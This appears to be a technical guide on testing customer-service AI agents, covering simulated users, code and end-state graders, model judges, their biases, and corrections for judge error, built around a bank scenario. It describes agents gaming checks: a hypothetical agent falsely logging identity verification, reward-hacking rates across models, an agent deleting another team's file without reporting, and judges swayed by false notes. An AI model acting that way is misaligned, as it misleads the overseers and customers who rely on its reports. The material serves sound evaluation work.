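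Simulated users should be compared with real people scenario by scenario. If people succeed in scenarios 1 to 6 out of ten and simulated users succeed in scenarios 5 to 10, both have a success rate of 60%, but they agree on only two scenarios. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) scores simulators on this kind of agreement, and on whether the agent or the user caused each failure. Simulated users can also match people's outcomes but make different choices. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025), Sun, Lu and colleagues had 40 people shop with Amazon's assistant and then simulated each of them. The simulated shoppers' decisions to buy or not to buy closely matched the people's, but only about 2% of the pairs chose the same product.

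The bank's report should say who played the customers in its tests. For example, it might report that the agent never changed an account too early in 2,000 conversations with customers played by two named models, and that 60 recruited speakers of American English had similar results on 30 of the scenarios. These results would not show that the agent is ready for customers who write in Indian English, or that 95% of callers will get what they need.

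## Grading the conversation: code checks, end-state checks and model judges

A finished test conversation leaves a transcript and a database, and something must then mark each criterion as met or not met. Four kinds of grader can do this. For each criterion, the tester should go down this list and stop at the first grader that can settle it:

1. Code that checks the format of a message or the tool calls: which tools the agent called, with what arguments and in what order.
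2. Code that checks the end state, by comparing the records after the conversation with the records that ought to be there.
3. A model judge, for anything that depends on what somebody meant.
4. A person, for criteria on which the judge makes too many mistakes, or where one mistake would be too costly.

Code checks come first because they cost almost nothing to run and give the same verdict every time. When a code check is wrong, it is wrong in the same way on every transcript, so an engineer who finds the mistake can fix it once. A model judge's mistakes are less consistent and harder to find. Most transcripts have to meet different kinds of criteria, so they need several graders.

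### One transcript, four graders

Suppose Maria Keller, the simulated customer whose phone number is out of date in the bank's records, asks for an $800 limit and gives her date of birth. This time the agent doesn't ask for a second detail. It opens her file, copies the old phone number from it, and logs her as verified with both details. It then raises the limit and tells her. If asked, Keller would have given her email address and got the same limit, so the final database is what the scenario requires.

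| Grader | What it checks | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Code, tool calls | The agent raised the limit once, on the right card, to $800, after logging two details that match the record | Pass |
| Code, end state | The limit is $800 and no other account data changed | Pass |
| Model judge | Keller's own messages contained two matching details before the change | Fail |
| Person | The judge read the messages correctly, and the bank's rule allows no exception here | Fail confirmed |

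The first check passes because it relies on a log entry the agent wrote. The judge has to find the evidence in Keller's messages, which contain only a date of birth.

Once a person has confirmed the failure, the tester can write a better code check. Keller doesn't know that the bank still has her old number, so she would never give it. If that number appears in the verification log, the agent must have copied it from the file, and one line of code can detect this in every later run. A more general check would search the customer's messages for each logged detail. That works for email addresses, and for phone numbers if the code ignores spaces, but it would raise false alarms over a birthday written in words or a misspelt street, so the judge still has to check those.

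### What an end-state check misses

End-state checks are popular because they accept any route to the right result, but for the same reason they can miss errors made along the way, as Sikaroudi's unconfirmed booking changes showed. An agent at the bank could raise Keller's limit to $8,000, notice the mistake and lower it to $800, and the final record would be correct. It could also open another customer's file, read out a card's security code or tell Keller that her limit is $8,000 when it is $800, and none of this would appear in the account data.

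*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) recommends three precautions for end-state checks. The expected result should include every state a successful agent could produce. The comparison should cover records that should stay the same as well as those that should change. The required change should be complex enough that an agent is unlikely to make it by accident.

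They also found checks that measured the wrong thing. One security benchmark counted an attack as successful if a certain command appeared in the database's log, whether or not the database had executed it. This overstated agents' performance by 32.5%. The bank agent's "verified" log entry is similarly weak evidence.

### Doing nothing, and cheating

In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 6% of its retail tasks, the user asks for something the policy forbids, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The right outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns only empty replies passes all of these tasks, as Zhu and colleagues point out. On the airline tasks, it outscored an agent running on GPT-4o, which completed 35%. Another 2% of airline tasks and 3.6% of retail tasks are graded only on whether a piece of text from the database appears in the agent's messages, so an agent can pass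 them by printing the whole database.

The problem would be worse at the bank, where the agent should raise the limit in only 33 of the 162 combinations of customer details and limit history. If a tester ran one scenario per combination and checked only the final limit, an agent that never replied would pass 129 of them, or 80%.

Model judges don't always prevent this. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the judge accepted an empty reply as correct wherever the expected answer was "N/A". A sensible precaution is to run a do-nothing agent and an always-refuse agent through the scenarios before testing the real one. Any scenario the do-nothing agent passes needs another criterion, such as "asks for a second detail". The always-refuse agent should fail every scenario in which the customer is entitled to the change.

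A capable agent can also satisfy a check while defeating its purpose, which researchers call reward hacking. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) includes skipped verification steps among the shortcuts it measures, so the agent that copied Keller's phone number is a fairly typical case.

How often agents cheat depends heavily on the model. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives further figures from the same test:

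| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. The estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. The data therefore can't reliably distinguish neighbouring models in the table, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be chance.

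Cheating can inflate scores considerably. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on security tasks and found that excluding passes that involved cheating lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check, according to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In its experiments, models didn't consistently acknowledge attempted cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports AISI's cheating rates for individual models over 475 runs each, including 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

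The bank's agent has fewer opportunities to cheat than one that can run arbitrary commands, and the bank can remove some of them. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes to the environment cut the rate of exploits from about 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success. For the identity rule, the lookup tool could report only whether a detail matches, so the agent would have no phone number to copy.

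The bank should also keep the criteria out of the agent's instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work, 33% cheated.

If the shortcut remains, a tester can make its use detectable. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in computing tasks so that code can identify the agents that take them, and Keller's old phone number works the same way. A model judge can help detect cheating that nobody anticipated. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared ways of detecting cheating on programming tasks and found that a model judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that hidden tests added little.

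### Building a model judge

A model judge consists of a prompt, a model and some code that turns the reply into a verdict. The prompt contains one or more criteria and the material to grade. For the identity rule, the judge needs the numbered messages, every tool call with its result, and Keller's record as it stood at the start. Without the record, it can't check whether the details she gave were correct. It doesn't need a scenario title such as "agent skips verification" or another grader's verdict, and either could influence the judge's verdict.

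The tester can have the judge grade each criterion in a separate request or all of them in one. Keller's scenario has four criteria, so grading 2,000 conversations would take 8,000 separate requests or 2,000 combined ones. But when a model grades several criteria in one reply, its answer on one becomes part of the input for the next. A polite, successful conversation could then get a good mark on verification too, much as the human evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* merged separate criteria into general impressions. A reasonable compromise is to grade each prohibition separately and group the minor questions of quality. The bank can test this by grading 50 of its own transcripts both ways.

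The judge should write its reasoning before its verdict, because reasoning written afterward can't affect the verdict and may only justify it. For the identity criterion, the judge could first list each detail with the number of the message in which the customer gave it and the matching value in the record. Code can then confirm that each cited message came from the customer. This will catch errors such as citing a tool result as the source of the phone number.

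The judge also needs a "cannot tell" option, equivalent to Song's "indeterminate" verdict. Without it, the judge must guess when a lookup failed or part of the transcript is missing.

The software may also be unable to interpret a judge's reply. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) had pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better. If the software couldn't read a judge's first verdict, it recorded a vote for answer A, and if it couldn't read a later one, it repeated the previous vote. Debate appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 31.7 percentage points, but the software hadn't saved the raw replies, so nobody could determine how much of the gain came from these defaults. The bank should save every raw reply, repeat the request when it can't read one, and never count an unreadable verdict as a pass.

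Finally, the judge can grade one turn at a time or the whole conversation. Turn-by-turn grading suits criteria such as replying in the customer's language, and it shows where the agent went wrong. But the reply "Your limit is now $800" is wrong only because of what Keller did and didn't write earlier, so a judge of the identity rule needs the whole conversation, or at least an accurate list of the details she has given so far.

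### The ordering-agent study

A judge can find defects without affecting a release. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for brands in South-East Asia. The agent searches a menu, fills a cart and answers questions, and it is supposed to place an order only after the customer explicitly confirms it. In the study, it served a Singapore coffee brand whose customers write in English and Mandarin. Software generated test conversations, called rounds, from 34 families of scenarios, including cancellations, dietary needs and large group orders. Each round had five to nine customer turns.

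A model judge marked each round pass or fail on intent, brand voice and personalization. It could also note a suspected bug. A separate release gate determined whether the round passed. People then read the full transcripts and tool calls, and recorded a defect pattern only if the same behaviour recurred across several rounds, scenario families or languages.

In the first batch, people found nine patterns, and Zhang and colleagues credit the gate with catching two. In the second batch, of 100 rounds, people confirmed 23 defects and identified seven more patterns, but the gate marked none of the rounds as failed. Engineers fixed some of the faults before the third batch. In that batch, reviewers raised 147 suspected issues, and a second check designed to refute them confirmed 85. The batch added 14 patterns, several of which were old faults that had returned.

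To find out why the gate missed so much, Zhang and colleagues examined the judge's output for 220 rounds, all of which the gate had passed. The judge had written a bug note in 125 of them. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the confirmation step or the cart, and the judge had scored 113 of those under brand voice.

Three separate failures could produce such a result, and each needs a different remedy.

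**Failure to notice.** In one round, the customer asked for the total for a flat white, asked two questions about coffee, and then wrote "ok cool, just confirm my order". The agent had to connect this with a proposal from three turns earlier. A judge that looks only at the last reply can't tell whether it did. Zhang and colleagues rate the judge's ability to catch a defect as "medium" when a single reply reveals it, and close to none when the evidence spans the session. These ratings describe example patterns and aren't measured rates. They are also hard to reconcile with the 114 notes, most of which concern relations between turns. The number of real defects the judge missed is therefore unknown.

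**Failure to classify.** The judge had no category for half of the 30 patterns, which involved safety, order tracking, enforcing limits on the agent's actions, or recovering from a problem. One customer mentioned a dairy allergy and asked the agent to confirm the order anyway. The judge filed this under brand voice, so anyone who read only the scores would have seen a problem with tone.

**Failure to act.** The gate failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or violated a fixed assertion. Its code didn't use the judge's scores or notes, so even a perfect judge couldn't have blocked anything. In an earlier set of 381 rounds, the gate failed 121, all because the agent hadn't responded. It passed all 144 rounds in which the agent had responded and the judge had written a note.

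The title's "one in five" is therefore a poor estimate of how many defects a model judge can detect. The second batch (rounds 166 to 265) includes all of the first (rounds 166 to 196), so if the gate failed no rounds in the second, it can't have failed any in the first. The two patterns it supposedly caught probably came from a separate log of low scores.

Zhang and colleagues propose adding the missing categories and failing any round where the judge flags one of them or writes a bug note. They haven't tested this. The judge wrote notes in 57% of its rounds, so a gate that blocked on every note would fail more than half of them. When two people independently labelled 80 rounds, one found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and at least one of them found a defect in 16, or 20%. The samples may differ, but many of the judge's notes could well be false alarms.

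The study has other limits. It covers one agent, one brand and one judge, whose model the paper doesn't name. The generated rounds contained more difficult multi-turn situations than ordinary traffic would. One analyst established the 23 defects, and a keyword search sorted the notes. The two labellers disagreed on eight rounds, and in seven of those one of them had missed a real defect, so the human labels were probably incomplete too. A statistical correction such as the Rogan–Gladen formula can't recover the true defect rate when a gate flags no defects.

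The finding about the gate's wiring doesn't depend on these human labels, because it comes directly from the code and the logs. It also gives the bank an easy test, in which the tester feeds the Keller transcript into the grading software and confirms that the judge finds the missing detail, the identity criterion fails and the gate blocks the release. The test is worth repeating after every change to the judge's prompt or the gate.

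### Order, length and self-preference

In much of the research on judges' biases, a model chooses the better of two answers. The bank might use this method to decide which version of its agent handled a complaint better. Yang and colleagues compared eight judges: four sizes of the open model Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. They measured bias on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to be difficult for judges.

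Swapping the order of the two answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen model's verdicts and 11.7% to 14.7% of the MiniMax models' verdicts. When answers were padded with harmless generic text to test for a preference for length, bias was 54.7% for the smallest Qwen model and about 13% for MiniMax.

The more accurate judges were much less sensitive to the order of the answers (a correlation of −0.957 across the eight judges). This may be because a judge that can recognise the better answer relies less on superficial cues. Some pairs are still too close for it to separate on merit, and order or length can then decide the result. Yang and colleagues don't claim to have established a mechanism, and the correlation comes from a single dataset.

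A judge that is better overall isn't necessarily better on every kind of material. No judge came first on all four of the study's datasets. The largest Qwen model was far more accurate than the smallest on LLMBar (67.8% against 46.3%). It was slightly less accurate on two other datasets, but those differences could be due to chance. No MiniMax release was reliably better than the one before it.

To control for order effects, a tester can ask the judge to compare the answers twice, swapping their order the second time, and accept a preference only if both verdicts agree. This problem doesn't arise when the judge marks criteria as met or not met, because it grades only one conversation. Length could still affect the verdict. To check, a tester can add a few polite but irrelevant sentences to transcripts with known verdicts and see whether any verdict changes.

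Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour output from its own model, is harder to isolate. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026), a study of how misleading notes affect judges, reports one possible sign of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its verdicts less often than Claude Opus 4.7 on two datasets where Sonnet had produced the work under review. That is consistent with self-preference, but the two judges may also differ in how easily a note sways them.

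A judge doesn't always favour conversations produced by its own model. In *Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, GPT-5.4 flagged far more violations in its own conversations than a Claude judge did. Using a judge from a different developer than the agent's is still an easy precaution, but the tester can't assume that it removes the bias or that the bias favours the agent.

### Judges that can use tools

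A judge with tools can query the database or run code instead of relying on the transcript, but Brown and colleagues found that this often doesn't help it resist misleading claims. They gave four judges the full record of an agent's work and tools to inspect the result, on five datasets where code could establish the correct verdict. Each judge graded every item three times, and the researchers used the majority verdict. They then added a sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion, and had the judge grade the item three more times.

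This false sentence overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the dataset. In one example, an agent had to move 200 rows into a new database. The judge found all 200 rows whether or not it was shown the sentence, but it passed the agent only when the sentence was absent. Even a casual remark from someone who admitted to only skimming the work overturned roughly one in ten correct verdicts.

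Brown and colleagues sorted the overturned verdicts into three kinds. In over-trust, the judge reaches the right conclusion in its reasoning and then reverses it to match the note. In hallucination, it invents evidence or a requirement. In under-investigation, it stops at the first sign that the note might be right. Over-trust accounted for 67% of the cases with the Sonnet judge and 75% with the Opus judge, while the two open models' failures were spread more evenly across the three kinds.

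Over-trust is relatively easy to detect because the judge's reasoning contradicts its verdict. If the bank's judge lists only one detail from Keller but still marks the identity criterion as met, code can flag the mismatch.

The more steps the Claude judges spent investigating, the more often the note overturned their verdict, while the open models showed the opposite pattern. The correlations were weak, at most 0.27 in either direction, and difficult cases may both take more steps and be easier to overturn. Still, these results don't support the idea that telling a judge to investigate longer will solve the problem.

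A note claiming that a fault existed had much more effect than one asking for a check, and "definitely" had more effect than "might". Attributing the claim to an expert increased its effect. On four of the five datasets, false claims of failure did more damage than false claims of success.

The researchers tested four defences on the Sonnet judge. These are the rates at which the note changed correct verdicts to wrong ones, and wrong verdicts to correct ones:

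| Defence | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 30% |
| One line warning that earlier reviews may be unreliable | 5% | 12% |
| Checklist requiring evidence for each requirement | 16% | 19% |
| Guidance distilled from the judge's past runs | 8% | 13% |
| Second pass that reviews every "fail" verdict | 16% | 29% |

Brown and colleagues stress that the defences also remove useful corrections, but the one-line warning is worth having if a judge is right about most transcripts. Suppose a judge would grade 90 of 100 transcripts correctly without a note. With a note that always contradicts its verdict, it would get about 16 of those 90 wrong and correct 3 of its 10 wrong ones. Adding the warning would reduce the losses to between 4 and 5 and the corrections to about 1. The real benefit may be smaller, because the researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note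 the judge would face.

The bank can avoid most of these notes by not showing the judge file names such as "failed_run_12", a tester's comments or verdicts from a cheaper first judge. The transcript itself is harder to clean up. In Keller's, the agent logged that she was verified, and the judge has to see that entry. Statements in the middle of a transcript still had about half the effect of those in the judge's instructions. The bank should therefore state in the criterion that the agent's log entry is not evidence of what the customer said.

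### Juries of similar judges

An obvious way to reduce errors is to ask several judges and take the majority verdict. If each judge is right with probability *p* and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right with probability

*p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.8, this gives 0.896, so two extra judges would remove almost half of the errors. But if all three misread the same transcript, the majority vote will also be wrong. Yang and colleagues estimated this dependence by sampling the same model repeatedly. The correlation between errors, written ρ, is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges that are always right or wrong together. On LLMBar, ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen juries and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax.

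The correction assumes that the chance of a right verdict varies from item to item, with an average of *p* and a spread that depends on ρ. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.7, a majority vote of three judges is right only 80.5% of the time, barely better than a single judge's 80%. On LLMBar, the correction predicted the juries' actual accuracy with a median error of 0.8 percentage points, compared with 7.8 for the formula that assumes independence.

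The paper's own example is less persuasive. Juries of one, three and five copies of the smallest Qwen model were right 46.3%, 47.5% and 48.2% of the time. Because that model was wrong more often than right, a majority of three would have been right only about 44% of the time even if the votes had been independent.

Juries that mixed models from different families also did worse than theory predicts for independent judges, perhaps because every judge had the same prompt and found the same pairs confusing.

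A second check is more useful when it uses different evidence from the first. A code check that finds Keller's old phone number in the verification log is probably more useful than four extra model judges that read the same transcript. People tend to miss different defects than models do, although the ordering-agent study shows that a single careful labeller can also miss one. For the identity rule, the bank should use both a code check and a model judge, and have people read every failure, every "cannot tell" and a random sample of the passes.

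## Measuring a model judge's errors and correcting for them

People who read a random sample of the conversations a judge passed will find some of the defects it missed. If they label the sample systematically, they also measure how often the judge is wrong, and the tester can use that error rate to correct the defect rate.

### Why agreement misleads when defects are rare

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 of the bank agent's conversations on the identity rule, and a careful reader then grades all of them too. These are illustrative figures:

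| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| No defect | 47 | 893 | 940 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the reader on 905 conversations, or 90.5%, but a judge that passed every conversation would agree on 940. Both figures are high because most conversations have no defect. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is only 0.15 for the judge in the table.

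Two separate rates are more informative. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real defects that the judge flags, here 12/60 = 0.20. Specificity is the share of defect-free conversations that it passes, here 893/940 = 0.95. Youden's index combines them:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

Here J is 0.15, the difference between how often the judge flags defective conversations (20%) and how often it flags clean ones (5%). A perfect judge has a J of 1, and a judge that passes everything or flags conversations at random has a J of 0.

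The index treats both kinds of error as equally bad, but a bank shouldn't. A judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.60 has the same index as one with the two figures reversed. For the identity rule, the first judge is clearly better, because people can dismiss false alarms but don't look at the defects a judge misses.

The total number of flags can also be right by accident. In the table, the judge flagged 59 conversations and 60 had defects, but only 12 conversations are in both groups. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge's errors also partly cancelled, with 8 in one direction and 16 in the other moving the overall rate by only 4 points. How much the errors cancel depends on the defect rate. If the bank's next version had twice as many defects, 120 in 1,000, the same judge would flag 68 conversations, and the bank might well ignore the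 rise from 5.9% to 6.8%.

### Labelling conversations to measure the judge

Few teams can read every conversation, so they have to estimate these rates from a sample:

1. Take the conversations from the current version of the agent, because the judge may be better at grading one version than another.
2. Have people label the flagged conversations and a larger random sample of the passed ones. Missed defects can only be among the passed ones.
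3. Hide the judge's verdict and reasoning from the readers.
4. Give part of the sample to a second reader, and have the policy's owner settle any disagreement.
5. Scale the counts up to the full set before calculating the rates.

The last step is easy to forget. Suppose people label all 59 flagged conversations from the table and 200 of the 941 passed ones. They confirm 12 defects among the flagged conversations and find 10 more among the passed ones. Pooling these labels gives a sensitivity of 12/22 = 0.55. But the 10 missed defects represent about 47 in the full set (10 × 941/200), so the sensitivity is about 12/(12 + 47) = 0.20. This estimate is still rough, because 10 defects in 200 conversations are compatible with a true defect rate among passed conversations of about 2.4% to 9%, which puts the sensitivity between 0.12 and 0.34.

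Human labellers who see the judge's verdict tend to agree with it, which makes the judge look more accurate than it is. The labelling form in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* displayed the verdict, which the paper describes as a weakness.

A second reader is necessary because people miss defects too. In Zhang and colleagues' ordering-agent study, the two people who labelled the conversations had a kappa of 0.61 (95% interval 0.33 to 0.83). If readers overlook the same defects as the judge, the judge's measured sensitivity will be too high.

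Some methods select the sample that people label instead of drawing it purely at random. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh et al., 2026) draws 20 candidate samples and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them across the full set. This reduced the human labels needed by 32.5%. But the method estimates how well the judge's scores correlate with people's, not how many defects the judge misses. It also relies on other models' scores, which are of little use for finding a defect that every model overlooks. Because of these two limitations, a random sample is safer when the judge is checking a security rule.

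### Planted defects as a supplement

If only 6% of conversations have a defect, people have to read about 17 to find one. Adding defects on purpose takes less work. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) starts with a good answer and damages it in a known way, so nobody has to label the result. It cuts off the end, shuffles sentences, changes numbers, removes names or adds repetition, then asks the judge which version is better.

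KC tested one small judge, a compressed Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, on ten original answers in each of four languages. It chose the undamaged answer 81.5% of the time in English and 66.0% in Swahili. When KC swapped the order of the answers in each Swahili pair, the judge's two verdicts agreed for only 48% of the pairs. A bank that serves customers in several languages should therefore measure its judge's errors in each language.

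BabelJudge also has nine ways to damage the record of an agent's work, such as changing an argument, swapping one tool for another, deleting a step or altering a tool's result. KC reports no results for these, so how well judges detect them is still unknown.

The idea is still easy to apply to the bank. A tester can take a conversation in which Maria Keller gives her date of birth and email address, and remove the email address from her messages without changing the agent's actions. The judge should pass the original and fail the altered copy. Someone has to check that each change creates a defect, because some changes, such as deleting a redundant lookup, break no rule.

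A judge that misses such obvious defects isn't fit for use, but catching them all is only weak evidence that it is, because real failures can be subtler, as when the agent copied Keller's old phone number from her file. The tester should report the judge's sensitivity to planted defects separately and not use it in the correction that follows.

### Correcting the defect rate

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It takes only a few lines of algebra, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out for model judges. Let π be the true share of conversations with a defect and p the share that the judge flags. Flags come from the defects it catches and from its false alarms:

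p = sensitivity × π + (1 − specificity) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms that contain π gives

p = J × π + (1 − specificity)

and therefore

π = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In other words, the tester subtracts the false-alarm rate from the flagged rate and divides by Youden's index.

The same flag rate can correspond to very different defect rates, depending on the judge's sensitivity. Suppose the judge flags 10% of conversations and has a specificity of 0.95. If its sensitivity is 0.20, the corrected defect rate is 0.05/0.15, or 33%. In 1,000 conversations, 333 would be defective, and the judge would catch 67 of them and wrongly flag 33 sound ones. If its sensitivity is 0.80, the corrected rate is 0.05/0.75, or 6.7%.

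Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the lower sensitivity and an assumed specificity. Across the range of values they consider plausible, a flagged rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate between 29% and 56%.

If the judge flags nothing, p is 0 and the formula gives (specificity − 1)/J. For any judge with a positive index, this is zero or negative, however many defects there are. Some studies replace negative results with zero. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses a model to look for similar pairs in peer reviews. The model's false-alarm rate is 3.2%, so the paper sets the result to zero when the model flags fewer than 3.2% of pairs. Such a zero means only that there were no more flags than false alarms alone would produce.

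When a judge flags nothing, its measured error rates are also in doubt. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 should raise about five false alarms in 100 clean conversations, and the chance that it raises none is 0.6%. Something has probably changed or broken, as with the ordering agent's release gate, which never used the judge's output. No formula can recover the defect rate from such a result, so people have to read a sample of the conversations.

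### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The corrected rate is uncertain because the tester has only estimated p, the sensitivity and the specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine the three sources of uncertainty. (They treat a correct answer as the positive result, so their "sensitivity" is the specificity defined above.) With Se for sensitivity and Sp for specificity, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

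[ p(1 − p)/n + π² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ + (1 − π)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ ] / J²

where n is the number of conversations the judge graded, m₁ the number of labelled defects and m₀ the number of labelled clean conversations.

Suppose the judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 graded 2,000 conversations, and people labelled a random 200 of them and found 13 with a defect. The corrected rate of 6.7% has a 95% interval from about 2% to 11%. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, because nearly all the conversations are clean and a small error in the false-alarm rate applies to every one of them. For the judge with a sensitivity of 0.20, the interval around 33% runs from about 5% to 62%, which is too wide to be useful for a release decision.

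Too few labels of either kind can ruin the correction. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the specificity for one catalogue depended on only three labelled examples, and three of its four corrected rates came out below zero.

### When the agent changes and the judge stays the same

A bank may not need the exact defect rate if it only wants to know whether a new version of its agent is better than the old one. If the same judge grades both versions with the same prompt, its mistakes would plausibly cancel out. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this on 35 publicly released coding agents built on the same framework with different models and settings.

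The agents had written patches for the same 250 issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems on which test programs determine whether a patch works. Li chose 20 pairs of successive versions before collecting any verdicts. Three judges read each issue and patch without seeing or running the tests, and decided whether the patch solved the problem. A fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, became unavailable partway through. These are the results for the other three:

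| Judge | Failed patches accepted: median | Failed patches accepted: range across agents | Working patches rejected: median | Release decisions that differed from the tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 65.7% | 7.5–95.0% | 9.6% | 4 of 20 |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.0% | 9.5–90.0% | 13.1% | 4 of 20 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 40.0% | 2.0–69.0% | 22.2% | 3 of 20 |

Sensitivity is 1 minus the share of failures that a judge accepts, so the judges typically caught between 34% and 60% of the failed patches.

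They were also worse at catching the failures of better agents. When Li compared failed patches for the same issue, the judges accepted those from the more successful half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than those from the other half. The pattern recurred on the same issues with eight configurations of another framework, OpenHands.

A weaker sign of it appears in AgentRewardBench, a set of web agents' runs that experts have labelled as successes or failures. Li analysed 1,106 of these runs, by four agents. All 15 automatic evaluators were more likely to accept the strongest agent's failures than other agents' failures on the same tasks, by 5.0 points on average, and less likely to accept the weakest agent's, by 6.7 points. With only four agents, this could be chance. The labels are also imperfect, since two experts agreed on only 89.3% of the runs they both labelled.

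This is worrying for anyone who tests successive versions of an agent, because improving the agent may make its remaining failures harder for the judge to catch. The cause is unclear. Better agents may describe their work more persuasively, but judges who were shown each agent's closing message didn't accept measurably more failures. The tests may also wrongly fail good patches. A separate model disputed the tests' verdict on 23% of the failed patches that most of the judges had accepted, but it did so no more often for stronger agents. No human reviewers have checked the patches yet.

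Three judges and 20 pairs give 60 release decisions, and 11 of them differed from the decision based on running the tests. In eight of the 11, the judge's verdicts showed an improvement that the test results couldn't establish, and in the other three the reverse happened. In one of the eight, the tests showed a fall of 0.4 percentage points in the share of issues solved, while GPT-6 Sol's verdicts showed a clear gain of 9.6 points.

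Li detected a version-dependent error in 32 of the 60 comparisons (53%), compared with about 1% in simulations where the judge's errors didn't depend on the version. This is better evidence of version-dependent errors than the 11 disagreements, which don't show them by themselves. The simulated judge disagreed with the tests even more often, in about 33% of cases, because random errors also hide real differences.

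### A judge that preferred the worse customer-service agent

Li also had four judges grade conversations from τ-bench, in which GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had each attempted 155 customer-service tasks four times. On the online-shop tasks, Claude succeeded in 71.1% of attempts and GPT-4o in 62.0%, according to the final database. Three judges' verdicts also put Claude ahead, but by too wide a margin. GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put GPT-4o ahead by 17.8 points (95% interval 11.8 to 24.1).

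Part of the explanation is a rule in the shop's policy that an agent shouldn't call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. Claude broke this rule about seven times in a typical successful conversation, and GPT-4o rarely did. The database check doesn't test for it. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of the successful Claude conversations that it marked as failures, and in none of the successful GPT-4o conversations that it marked as failures.

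GPT-6 Sol's grading is defensible under the written policy. It was grading compliance, while the reference measured whether the customer got the right result. A statistical correction can't determine which of these the bank cares about. The bank has to decide that before anyone labels a conversation, or the people labeling will disagree in the same way.

### Why the old version's calibration made things worse

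The Rogan–Gladen correction can make comparisons between versions less accurate when the tester, to save labels, measures the judge's error rates on the old version and uses them to correct the new version's score. When Li tried this with the coding agents, it made 59 of the 60 comparisons worse. The average error in the estimated difference between versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points.

Suppose a judge accepts 80% of the old version's working patches and 50% of its failed ones, so Youden's index is 0.3. The new version truly succeeds on 70% of issues. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it accepts 0.8 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 71% of the new patches, and the correction recovers the true success rate, (71% − 50%)/0.3 = 70%.

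Now suppose the new version's failures are more convincing and the judge accepts 60% of them. It accepts 74% of all the patches, and the correction with the old rates gives (74 − 50)/0.3 = 80%. The change in the judge's errors moved the raw score by 3 points, and the correction turned that into an error of 10. In general,

error after correction = shift in the raw score caused by the change in judge error / J

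where J is the index measured on the old version. In Li's version pairs, each judge's median index was between 0.19 and 0.38, so the correction typically multiplied such shifts by about three to five.

Reusing the calibration also multiplies ordinary sampling noise. In Li's simulations of a judge whose error rates didn't depend on the version, it still increased the average error by a factor of about 1.7. With the real judges, the factor was 5.2.

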